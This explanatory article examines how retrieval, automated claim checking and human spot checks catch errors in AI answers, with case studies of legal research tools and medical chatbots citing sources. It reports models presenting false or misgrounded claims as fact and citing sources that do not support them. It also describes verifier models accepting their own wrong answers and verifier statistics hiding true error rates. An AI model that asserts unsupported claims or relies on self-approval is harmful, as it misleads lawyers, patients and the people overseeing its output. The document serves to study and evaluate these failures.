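# How well retrieval, automated fact-checking and human spot checks catch errors in high-stakes AI answers

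## The three checks and how their error rates combine

Large language models write text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Lawyers use them to find case law, doctors to draft messages to patients, and officials to write reports. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 UNESCO survey in which 40% of the judges, lawyers and other court staff who responded had already used ChatGPT or a similar tool for work. The models write fluently whether or not they are right. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Researchers differ on exactly what counts as one, so a hallucination rate means little without the definition used to measure it.

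Organisations that use AI answers where mistakes can do serious harm mostly rely on some mix of three safeguards. Retrieval gives the model documents to write from. Automated claim checking compares what the model wrote with a trusted source. In human review, a person checks every answer, or a sample of them, before they are used. All three let some errors through, and the automated ones can add new errors. The number of errors that remain depends on how often each safeguard fails and whether they fail on the same claims.

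### Writing from retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system finds documents relevant to a question, and a language model writes its answer from them. Before any questions arrive, a program splits a collection of documents, such as statutes or clinical guidelines, into passages. A small model converts each passage into a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and the system stores these lists as an index. When a question arrives, the system converts it the same way and retrieves the nearest passages. Many systems then use another model to compare the question with each passage and rerank the results. The language model receives the question and the best passages, then writes an answer. In tools for professionals, it usually cites the passages it used.

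*SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic design, in which all these steps run once and in one direction. If the search returns the wrong passages, no later step repeats it.

Every step of a retrieval pipeline can fail. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built one, ran it on 3,108 English questions from fields such as finance, law and medicine, and traced its 832 wrong answers to the step that caused them. Splitting the documents into passages accounted for 239, the search for 262, reranking for 59 and writing the answer for 272. These figures are rough, because an automated classifier did the tracing and agreed with human annotators on the step only 58% of the time. In one case, the search missed the passage explaining why the Philippines is prone to typhoons because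 the passage referred to "the country" and had been separated from the text that named it. Outright fabrication, which is what most people mean by hallucination, was the main fault in only 34 of the wrong answers, while in 178 the model had misread passages it was given.

A similarity search also returns the nearest passages even when the collection does not contain the answer, and no tuning of the search will fix this. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, gave twelve models passages that were on topic but lacked the needed fact, and told them to reply "unanswerable" when this happened. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of these questions. Some also refused up to 29.7% of the questions that the passages did answer. These were open models of modest size, so the rates may not apply to large commercial models, but any model that relies on such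 a search can receive passages that lack the answer.

### Checking claim by claim

Claim checking starts from a finished answer. A program, usually a language model, splits the answer into claims, which are single factual statements small enough to check separately. It then looks for evidence on each claim in the documents the answer cites or in another trusted source. A verifier judges whether the claim agrees with the evidence. The verifier may be another language model or an ordinary program that looks up a value in a database. Claims that fail are rewritten or removed.

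Splitting a sentence into separate claims can change its meaning. For example, a careless split of "The dose is 5 mg for patients under 60 kg" yields "The dose is 5 mg", which is a different claim. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) treats this loss of context as the main risk of splitting, and *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) hypothesizes that splitting helps only when each part gets its own evidence and a reliable verdict. Errors also occur in the judging step. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found statements with several parts that passed on evidence for only some of them, and verifiers that accepted outdated evidence.

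### Human review and the correction loop

In a spot check, a person examines a sample of outputs before or after use, whereas full review covers every output before anyone uses it. A reviewer can miss an error because they don't know the answer, don't open the source, or show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A spot check also misses any error outside the sample.

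Retrieval and automated fact-checking work together in a correction loop. The model writes an answer from retrieved passages, the verifier flags the claims that fail, the model rewrites those claims using the evidence, and the verifier checks again. The loop ends when the verifier flags nothing more or after a set number of rounds. A person may then review the result.

The loop ends when the verifier approves an answer, so any error the verifier accepts remains. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open models answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers. On average, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. When the verdicts served as feedback over five rounds, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up still wrong and still accepted. The loop corrected at most 5.9%. A model that checks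 itself without any outside source is the weakest version of this design, and a loop with a good reference database does far better.

### Existence, support and truth

People who say that a citation "checks out" may mean any of three things, and it pays to keep them apart.

*Does the source exist?* A lookup in a catalogue or a case-law database usually settles this.

*Does the source support the claim?* A person or a model has to read the source to answer this. *Citation Failure* (2025) gives a useful test, which counts a statement s as supported by evidence E if the sentence "according to E, s" is true.

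*Is the claim true and complete?* A supported claim can still be false if the source is wrong, outdated or about something else. For example, if a guideline recommended a drug in 2015 and its publisher withdrew the advice in 2022, an answer that cites the 2015 text would pass the existence and support checks but still be bad advice.

AI answers often cite real papers that don't fully support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical research questions for AI systems, includes an audit of the citations that three models produced. For one of them, DeepSeek-V4, 3,342 citations led to a real paper. A judge model that read the titles and abstracts rated 41% of these as supporting the claim, 46% as partly supporting it and 13% as the wrong paper. A second judge model put the share of wrong papers at 8%, so such figures are rough. In law, *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) assumes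 that the cited authority exists and tests only whether the cited page supports the proposition.

Most automated verifiers check only whether the source supports a claim, often by design. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests clinical answers, instructs its judge model to treat the quoted guideline text as the only evidence and to use no outside knowledge. That rule is right for auditing a quotation, but it doesn't establish whether the claim is true. Completeness is even harder to check, because an omission leaves no claim to verify. If an answer lists four correct facts about a drug but leaves out the interaction that matters to this patient, a verifier that works claim by claim will pass all four facts and miss the omission.

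### The errors that remain

Recall and precision measure how well a check detects errors. Recall is the share of real errors that the check flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct claims that it flags.

A check can raise a false alarm when its reference data are unsuitable, even if the comparison is done correctly. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, compared models' statements about materials with a database and got 116 flags on the band gap, an electronic property. In 107 of those cases, the model had given a correct experimental value, while the database held calculated values, which are systematically too low.

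Now let p be the share of claims that are wrong before the check and r the recall. Let c be the share of caught errors that the correction step really fixes, f the false-alarm rate, and h the share of false alarms that the correction step turns into new errors. Then:

**residual error = p(1 − rc) + (1 − p)fh**

An original error is removed only if the check flags it and the rewrite fixes it, which happens with probability rc, so a share 1 − rc of the original errors remains. A correct claim becomes wrong only if the check flags it by mistake and the rewrite then introduces an error, which happens with probability fh.

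Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong. Checking catches 80% of the wrong claims (the recall) and flags 5% of the correct ones (the false-alarm rate). The rewrite then fixes 90% of the caught errors and makes 10% of the flagged correct claims wrong.

| | Claims | Flagged | Wrong after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong at the start | 50 | 40 | 14 |
| Correct at the start | 950 | 47.5 | 4.75 |
| Total | 1,000 | 87.5 | 18.75 |

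The check flags about 88 claims, but only 46% of them are real errors. About 19 errors remain: ten that the check missed, four that it caught but the rewrite did not fix, and about five that the rewrite introduced. The error rate has fallen from 5% to 1.9% of claims. The share of answers with an error could be much higher. If the 1,000 claims come from 50 answers of 20 claims each, as many as 19 of the 50 answers could contain an error.

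Precision is low despite the 80% recall because correct claims, which can raise false alarms, outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1. Precision would be even lower with a more accurate model. If only 10 in 1,000 claims were wrong, the same check would flag 8 errors and about 50 correct claims.

If the initial error rate is low enough, a check corrupts more answers than it corrects. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) calculates the break-even point from the rate at which a check corrects wrong answers (rc in the formula) and the rate at which it corrupts right ones (fh). At 95% initial accuracy there are 19 right answers for every wrong one, so even a check that corrected every error could not make up for a corruption rate above 1 in 19. In the example the corruption rate is only 0.5%, so the check corrects more claims than it corrupts as long as more than about 0.7% of them start out wrong.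 Real corruption rates can be much higher. When Reitich gave Llama 3.2 another model's worked solution to each of 500 arithmetic problems, Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers and corrupted 114 of its 419 right ones.

Polat and colleagues, who derived the same formula in different notation, measured these quantities for several kinds of chemical claim. Once their system had flagged an error and supplied the correct value from the database, the model fixed it 80% to 97% of the time. Recall varied much more, from 19% to 94%, so how well a check worked depended almost entirely on how many errors it detected. For molecular formulas, the initial error rate was 22%, recall was 82% and the repair rate was 97%. With these values, the first term of the formula alone predicts a residual error rate of 4.5%, close to the observed 4%.

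However, a verifier's recall depends on whose errors it has to find. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had one inexpensive model judge other models' answers to school mathematics problems. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model and 55% of those from a model 28 times as large, presumably because the larger model's mistakes were subtler. Recall measured on last year's model may therefore be too high an estimate for this year's. On harder problems, a stronger verifier missed only about 5% of the errors, but it also rejected some correct answers, turning down 46% of all answers when 39% were wrong.

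### What a spot check can do

Suppose that a person now reads a random tenth of the 1,000 claims and notices 60% of the errors in them. Those 100 claims contain about two of the 19 remaining errors, and the reader notices about one, so roughly 18 remain. The share of errors a spot check removes is the fraction of claims sampled times the fraction of errors the reader notices, which here is 10% times 60%, or 6%. If the same person read every claim equally carefully, they would remove about 11 errors and leave 7 or 8. When the spot check happens after the answers are used, as it often does, even the error the reader finds has already reached someone.

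The sample lets an organisation estimate the error rate. One noticed error in 100 claims suggests a rate of about 1%, or nearly 2% after adjusting for the 40% of errors that the reader overlooks, though a count this small leaves wide uncertainty. The estimate can lead the organisation to repair its index, replace the verifier or stop using the system, and those decisions can prevent far more errors than the reader will find by hand.

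The automated loop cannot produce this estimate on its own. In the experiment by Rajput and colleagues, a system routed a model's answers through a verifier, and every measure that came from the verifier showed an error rate of about 3%. The true rate, which the researchers knew from correct answers they had hidden from the verifier, varied between 14% and 32%. The verifier's statistics counted the errors it accepted as correct answers, so only a judgement that does not pass through the verifier can reveal them.

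The best sample to check depends on whether the reviewer wants to remove errors or estimate how many remain. In the worked example, the 88 flagged and rewritten claims contain about nine of the 19 remaining errors. A reviewer who read those 88 instead of a random 100 would remove about five errors rather than one, for slightly less work. But they would see none of the ten errors that the check missed, so they could not estimate its recall. To estimate how many errors remain, the reviewer has to sample at random from all the claims, including those that passed.

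### When miss rates multiply

The miss rates of several checks can be multiplied only if the checks fail independently. In that case, if the automated check misses 20% of errors and a full human review misses 40%, then 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% of errors get past both. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company FlowX.AI, uses this calculation to describe a six-layer design for businesses and states that the layers must fail independently.

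The product of the miss rates is correct only if errors that slip past one layer are no harder for the next layer to catch than other errors. Usually they are harder, because the first layer has already caught the crude ones. If the automated check misses 20% of errors and the reviewer overlooks 80% of those, 16% get past both, twice the 8% that the product predicts.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, generalizes this. In this model, each error has its own probability α of passing a check, low for crude errors and high for subtle ones. The share of errors that pass k checks in a row is the average of α^k. Multiplication instead raises the average α to the power k, which is never larger than the true share and is smaller for two or more checks whenever α varies between errors. In Han's calculated example, half of the answers start out wrong, each check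 passes 30% of the errors on average, and the verdicts of any two checks on the same error have a correlation of 0.3. Among the answers that pass two checks, multiplication gives 8.3% wrong, while the correct figure is 13.3%. After five checks the figures are 0.24% and 4.7%, a factor of 20. If some errors pass every check of a given kind, adding more checks of that kind will not remove them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they had chosen the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. The agreement among accurate models gives reason to doubt that better models will make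 better independent checkers.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tests a task closer to the verifier's than answering exam questions. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli converts the average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, into an effective number of independent votes, k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, this comes to about 2.2. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Human annotators showed medium or high disagreement on two-thirds of the items, so some of the 51 shared errors may reflect the answer key more than the models. Still, item difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's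 accuracy and that of independent voters.

The pattern also holds in law. Manrique and colleagues tested 15 models, without access to documents, on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

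*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), by contrast, reports that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks when the models checked other systems' work. This is far from total overlap, but it doesn't mean the errors were independent. If overlap means shared errors as a fraction of all the errors that either of two models makes, independent verifiers would reach 16% only if each were wrong on about 28% of the items. At lower error rates, a 16% overlap would suggest that the models tend to make the same mistakes.

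Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested AI review on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and text. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other model, so the gain may come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. The study is small, and Song had to discard part of the data because its origin was uncertain.

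A second model therefore helps, but much less than multiplying the error rates would suggest. A different source of evidence probably helps more, as with the database in the work of Polat and colleagues, which supplied facts the models had never learned. Human review can also catch fewer errors than expected if the reviewer reads only the AI's answer and the passages it cites, because the model and the verifier had the same evidence. If the search returned a superseded guideline, the answer will follow it, the verifier will find the claim supported, and the reviewer will see a matching quotation.

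## Legal research tools that answer from case-law databases

Case-law databases contain many opinions that courts have since overruled, and a search for similar text finds these as easily as the opinions that replaced them. In the United States, a rule may also hold in one state or federal circuit but not in another. A tool that answers legal questions from such a database has to find text on the right subject, then check whether it is still law and in which jurisdictions.

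LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have long dominated the American market for legal research. LexisNexis introduced its AI research tool, Lexis+ AI, in October 2023. Thomson Reuters followed in November with AI-Assisted Research, which searches the cases and statutes in its Westlaw database. In January 2024 it added Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only guides and articles by the company's own lawyers. All three tools use RAG, which the companies advertised as a remedy for hallucination. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the first preregistered test of such tools, points out that neither company published evidence for these claims.

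### The Stanford test

The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, assembled 202 legal questions and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024. With one exception, they had not yet put any of the questions to the tools, so they could not have picked the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam practice papers. Seventy depended on the jurisdiction or the date, such as questions about overturned cases. Another 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of those 22 asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

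The team pasted each question into a new conversation in each product. For comparison, the team also gave GPT-4 the same questions without any documents and told the model to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary".

People with legal training then graded every answer by hand, first for correctness. A single false statement made an answer incorrect, but a true answer that only partly addressed the question still counted as correct. The graders also checked the citations in correct answers. An answer was *grounded* if its key statements cited valid and relevant authority, *ungrounded* if they had no citation, and *misgrounded* if the cited source did not support them or did not apply.

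The study uses these grades to classify each answer as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated. Accurate answers are correct and grounded, incomplete answers are refusals or ungrounded, and hallucinated answers are incorrect or misgrounded.

Magesh and colleagues apply a stricter test of grounding than most automated verifiers do. A verifier that compares a claim with the retrieved passage will pass a faithful summary of a case from the wrong state, while Magesh and colleagues count it as misgrounded. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, likewise argues that a cited authority must be real and must also fit the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the proceedings.

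To test the grading, a fourth person regraded 48 answers without seeing the first grades and agreed on the outcome for 85.4% of them. That is good agreement for legal work, though the two grades still differed on about one answer in seven.

The June 2024 preprint of the study gives the results for all four systems:

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
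| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% |
| GPT-4, no documents | 49% | 8% | 43% |

With 202 questions, sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way on the 17% figures and six or seven on the 33%.

All three legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but for Westlaw and Practical Law this was largely because they gave more incomplete answers. When incomplete answers are excluded, the hallucination rate is about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw, 46% for Practical Law and 47% for GPT-4, so only Lexis+ AI was clearly more reliable when it did answer.

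Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so comparing it with GPT-4 alone comes closest to showing what retrieval adds to a given model. Hallucinated answers fell from 43% with GPT-4 alone to 33% with Westlaw's tool, but accurate answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, and incomplete ones tripled. The comparison is rough because the product may have used a different version of GPT-4, and Thomson Reuters surely gave it different instructions. GPT-4 alone was also told not to hedge, which probably raised its hallucination rate and would make the legal tools look better by comparison.

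Westlaw also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Practical Law. Magesh and colleagues suggest this as one reason for its higher rate, since a longer answer has more statements that can be false. But length can't be the whole reason. If Lexis+ AI's answers were 350 words long with the same risk per word, its rate would rise from 21% to about 31%, still well below Westlaw's 44%.

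### How the tools went wrong

Each product lists the documents it retrieved, so the researchers could compare them with the answer and infer what probably caused each hallucination. For each tool, the table shows the percentage of hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. Some answers had several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
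|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's most common problem was retrieving the wrong documents. When asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal prosecutions, it relied on a source that defines moral turpitude, an unrelated term that sounds similar. Legal searches often require some legal analysis first. One bar exam question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Practical Law retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the answer depended on negligence law, which the question didn't mention.

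In other cases the tool found law on the right subject that had since been overturned. Lexis+ AI wrote that police may search a car for identification papers when the driver fails to produce them. That rule comes from a California case, *Arturo D.*, but the tool cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned *Arturo D.*, in support. Westlaw reported a ruling by a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, as the court's position, although the full court had since overruled the panel.

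Westlaw's most common problem was misreading relevant documents. One answer stated that when a lender receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan, part of the money counts as returned. It cited *Robers v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held the opposite. Another answer stated that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, but the cited passage only described an announcement by the defendant, which ran the game. Better search would not have prevented these errors, because Westlaw had already retrieved the relevant text.

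The tools had the least trouble with questions based on a false premise. On the registered questions of this kind, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw often corrected the user, while Ask Practical Law AI mostly refused to answer. The best-known false-premise question is why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the 2015 case that established a right to same-sex marriage. She had joined the majority, but Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise and attributed her dissent to her views on international copyright, according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*. The researchers had asked this question while preparing the study, so it isn't in the results.

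### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, published in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI and did not include Westlaw's tool. Critics objected that Lexis+ AI was a general research tool, while Ask Practical Law AI was a guide to legal practice. Thomson Reuters told LawSites, a legal technology blog, that Practical Law was not intended for primary-law research. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that the company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool.

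The critics had a point, because Practical Law's collection contains no cases or statutes, which largely explains why 63% of its answers were incomplete. LexisNexis, a competitor, used the comparison in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, which advertised an accuracy rate more than three times that of the Thomson Reuters product but acknowledged that the products were hard to compare directly.

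Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the researchers ran their questions on Westlaw between 23 and 27 May. This fairer comparison was worse for the company, with Westlaw hallucinating at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI, according to LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024).

Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, responded on Thomson Reuters' blog that internal tests had found about 90% accuracy. The tests used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study's error rate was higher because it included kinds of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

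Magesh and colleagues concede part of this. They made the questions hard on purpose, to test whether RAG had solved the problem as advertised, and they don't offer their rates as an estimate for everyday use. Only the vendors know what their customers ask. But hallucination rates were also high on the general research questions, the most typical use of these tools, so unusual questions can't explain all the errors. The 90% in Dahn's post would still mean that one answer in ten was inaccurate, and outsiders can't check the figure because the post doesn't include the questions or the grades.

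Jeff Pfeifer, LexisNexis's chief product officer, told LawSites that the researchers had taken "a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination" and that the company's own analysis had found a much lower rate. The company's promise covered only linked citations, which the system has matched to a document in its database and which a user can open. A missing link was a warning that the system could not validate the citation.

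This is a promise that the source exists. The researchers note that a tool could meet it by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question. The preprint reports a similar case from a real exchange. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure order written by another judge. The search had probably matched the judge's first name to the plaintiff's surname.

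Thomson Reuters' best-known claim was also narrower than it sounded. Dahn said in an interview that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". In the fuller quotation that LawSites printed, he explained that the company did not often see invented case names or statutes. The tools did far better by that measure than the headline rates suggest, although Westlaw once quoted a rule from a nonexistent paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure.

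### What a link is worth

Linking every citation to a document in the database should prevent citations of invented cases, which have embarrassed lawyers in court. It doesn't catch the errors involving *Robers* or *Lopez* unless the reader opens the case and reads it. A lawyer who sees a working link but doesn't read the case may trust the answer more than one without any citation, despite having less reason to.

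Opening the linked case may not be enough to catch an error. While preparing the study, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the standard for judging abortion restrictions. It gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The link, however, led to a different case that described *Casey*. No court had overturned that case, and LexisNexis's own citation service had marked it with a positive symbol. A reader who opened the link would have found support for the answer, and would have had to research *Casey* separately to learn that it had been overruled.

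In numerous answers, Westlaw stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, so readers had no link to follow to check it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system writes its text first, then adds citations and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, a safeguard against bad citations keeps the incorrect statements in the answer but removes the links from them, when these are the statements that most need checking.

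All this checking takes up time that the product is meant to save. Of 100 Lexis+ AI answers to questions like those in the study, about 17 would contain a hallucination, and a spot check of ten of those answers would typically include only one or two of the 17. Stanford HAI reports that the law firm Paul Weiss tested a different legal AI product for nearly a year and a half but produced no hard figures on time saved, because checking the answers made any gain difficult to measure.

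Dahn (2024) disputes that having to check AI answers defeats the purpose of these tools. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, he argues that lawyers should treat an AI answer like a textbook or journal article, which can also be wrong or out of date. He says they would have to read the cases before relying on them anyway, and the tool helps them find the right ones faster. By his account, most of the lawyers Thomson Reuters consulted wanted the product immediately, even with occasional errors.

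This is a good argument for lawyers who do read the cases, but it relies on their review, so retrieval cannot replace it. Dahn admits that entirely wrong answers are the most dangerous kind and that reading the cited sources does not always expose them. Even if errors fell to 1%, he writes, lawyers would still have to check 100% of answers. The researchers similarly see considerable value in the tools as the first step of research rather than the last word. The two sides disagree mainly about how many users will treat the tools that way.

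### Tests since 2024

The Stanford figures are for products as they were in spring 2024. LexisNexis released a new version of Lexis+ AI in late April, just as the researchers were finishing their tests of the old one. Several groups have since tested legal research tools, but none of the tests below repeats the Stanford questions on the current products.

The benchmarking company Vals AI published its *VLAIR* report on legal research in October 2025. Law firms supplied 200 questions with model answers, and lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who or what had written them. Three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The specialist products averaged six points more than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources. On a weighted score for accuracy, sources and presentation, the AI products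 got 74% to 78%, while a group of lawyers working without generative AI got 69%.

These accuracy scores are far higher than Stanford's 42% and 65%, but the two studies measured accuracy differently. Here, graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, and an answer with minor factual errors could still earn two. If 40% of answers earned three points and the rest earned two, the average would be 80%, yet the Stanford rules could count as many as 60% of those answers as hallucinated. The true share is probably much lower, since graders also took off points for omissions, but it can't be calculated from the published average. The questions also specified where to look, for example in federal case law, which made retrieval easier.

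The results also cover only vendors that agreed to publication, because Vals AI lets them withdraw beforehand. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025).

The best recent evidence on the market leaders, Westlaw and Lexis+ AI, comes from *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a study by Ho's group at Stanford. The study tested the two products' features for surveying the law of all 50 states. It used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, with the correct answers taken from a compilation by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw matched the compilation on 58% of the questions and Lexis+ AI on 64%, both below an ordinary RAG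 system from an earlier study.

Westlaw found 91% of the provisions in the compilation, but about half of its "yes" answers were wrong. For example, it treated laws on deducting child support from benefits as authority to deduct food stamp debts. Its 300-character limit on questions may have caused some of its errors, because the researchers had to cut most of the context. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions, but 69% of its "yes" answers were right.

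The group also tested STARA, a research tool that some of its members had helped build, and it scored 83%. They checked its 181 apparent false positives against the statutes and found that 135 were real provisions that the government lawyers had missed in six months of work. Correcting the answer key raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. Many of its remaining errors came from expired rules still printed in the code, such as a Michigan formula for benefit years that began before October 2000.

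The researchers didn't make the same full correction for the commercial tools, but on three questions they examined closely, only five of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives and three of Lexis+ AI's eight were provisions that the lawyers had missed. A complete correction would therefore probably help Westlaw much less than it helped STARA. None of these figures can be compared with the 2024 hallucination rates, which count written answers with at least one false statement rather than yes-or-no answers that disagree with a table.

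In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced public defenders put 100 questions to Google's NotebookLM, a general-purpose tool that had a small set of relevant briefs to draw on. They found problems in 66% of the answers. That figure includes failures to deal with legal nuance as well as hallucinations and wrong references, so it is broader than the Stanford measure. The result suggests that a small collection of relevant documents isn't enough to make the answers reliable.

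Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, built eight systems by combining two search methods with four language models. They asked 317 questions about the EU's data protection law and a national civil code, and counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or didn't support it. Depending on the system and the body of law, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one such claim. This range overlaps with Stanford's, but the definitions differ because the Stanford graders also checked whether the authority was valid.

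A newer model did not always hallucinate less. On the data protection questions, GPT-5 hallucinated in 36% of answers with semantic search, compared with 20% for the older GPT-4. With keyword search, the rates were 20% for GPT-5 and 31% for GPT-4. False premises caused little trouble in the Stanford test but led to high hallucination rates on a separate set of questions written by legal experts.

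The study by Das and colleagues also suggests how hard these errors are to find by reading. GPT-5 with keyword search made about 18 claims per answer on data protection law, and on average 1.5% of an answer's claims were hallucinated. But 30 of its 149 answers contained at least one hallucinated claim, and half of those 30 contained just one.

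## Medical answers with linked sources

Legal research tools search collections that their publishers select and maintain. But a chatbot that answers medical questions usually searches the open web, so the link after a sentence may lead to a national health agency, a journal article or a wellness blog. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verified Misguidance* that users treat such links as evidence but rarely open them. The links therefore protect readers only if the linked pages support the sentences.

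### How SourceCheckup works

Wu, Wu and colleagues measured this with a program called SourceCheckup in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025). Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, also worked on the Stanford test of legal tools.

Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article by four of the researchers, describes an early version of SourceCheckup. SourceCheckup first generates questions from the Mayo Clinic's fact pages for patients, articles for doctors in the reference work UpToDate, and posts on Reddit's r/AskDocs forum. A chatbot answers each question and lists its sources. SourceCheckup then splits the answer into statements, and GPT-4 judges whether the sources support each one.

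A statement passes if at least one source in the same answer supports it. This rule is generous, because a sentence linked to the first source passes even if only the third supports it, and a reader who opened the link would not find the fact there.

Some of the failures were serious. GPT-4 with web search wrote that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, and cited a source with the opposite conclusion. In another answer, it recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. The source covered only biphasic defibrillators, which use lower currents.

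To validate GPT-4 as the judge, doctors reviewed hundreds of statements with their sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other. It could do this without being more accurate than a single doctor, because a consensus filters out individual mistakes. Suppose three doctors each judge 90% of statements correctly and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree 82% of the time, but their majority verdict is right 97% of the time, so a model that is also right 90% of the time agrees with the majority 88% of the time. A judge as accurate as a single doctor is still good enough to estimate an overall rate.

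### Supported statements and supported answers

The published study covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one. Questions from Reddit, which are closest to what patients ask, gave the worst results. In the early version of the study, only 30% of GPT-4's answers to these questions were fully supported, even with web search.

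An answer is fully supported only if every statement in it is. If each statement is supported with probability s, independently of the others, an answer with n statements is fully supported with probability sⁿ. For ten statements at 95% each, that is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Support per statement | 5 statements | 10 statements | 20 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
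| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

If 70% of statements are supported, as for GPT-4o, the formula predicts that only 3% of ten-statement answers would be fully supported. Wu and colleagues found that just over half of answers were fully supported. The formula would give that result if answers had only two statements, but most medical answers are longer, so the unsupported statements are probably concentrated in some answers, while others have good sources throughout. A reader who finds one unsupported statement therefore has good reason to check the rest of that answer.

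### Measurements from 2026

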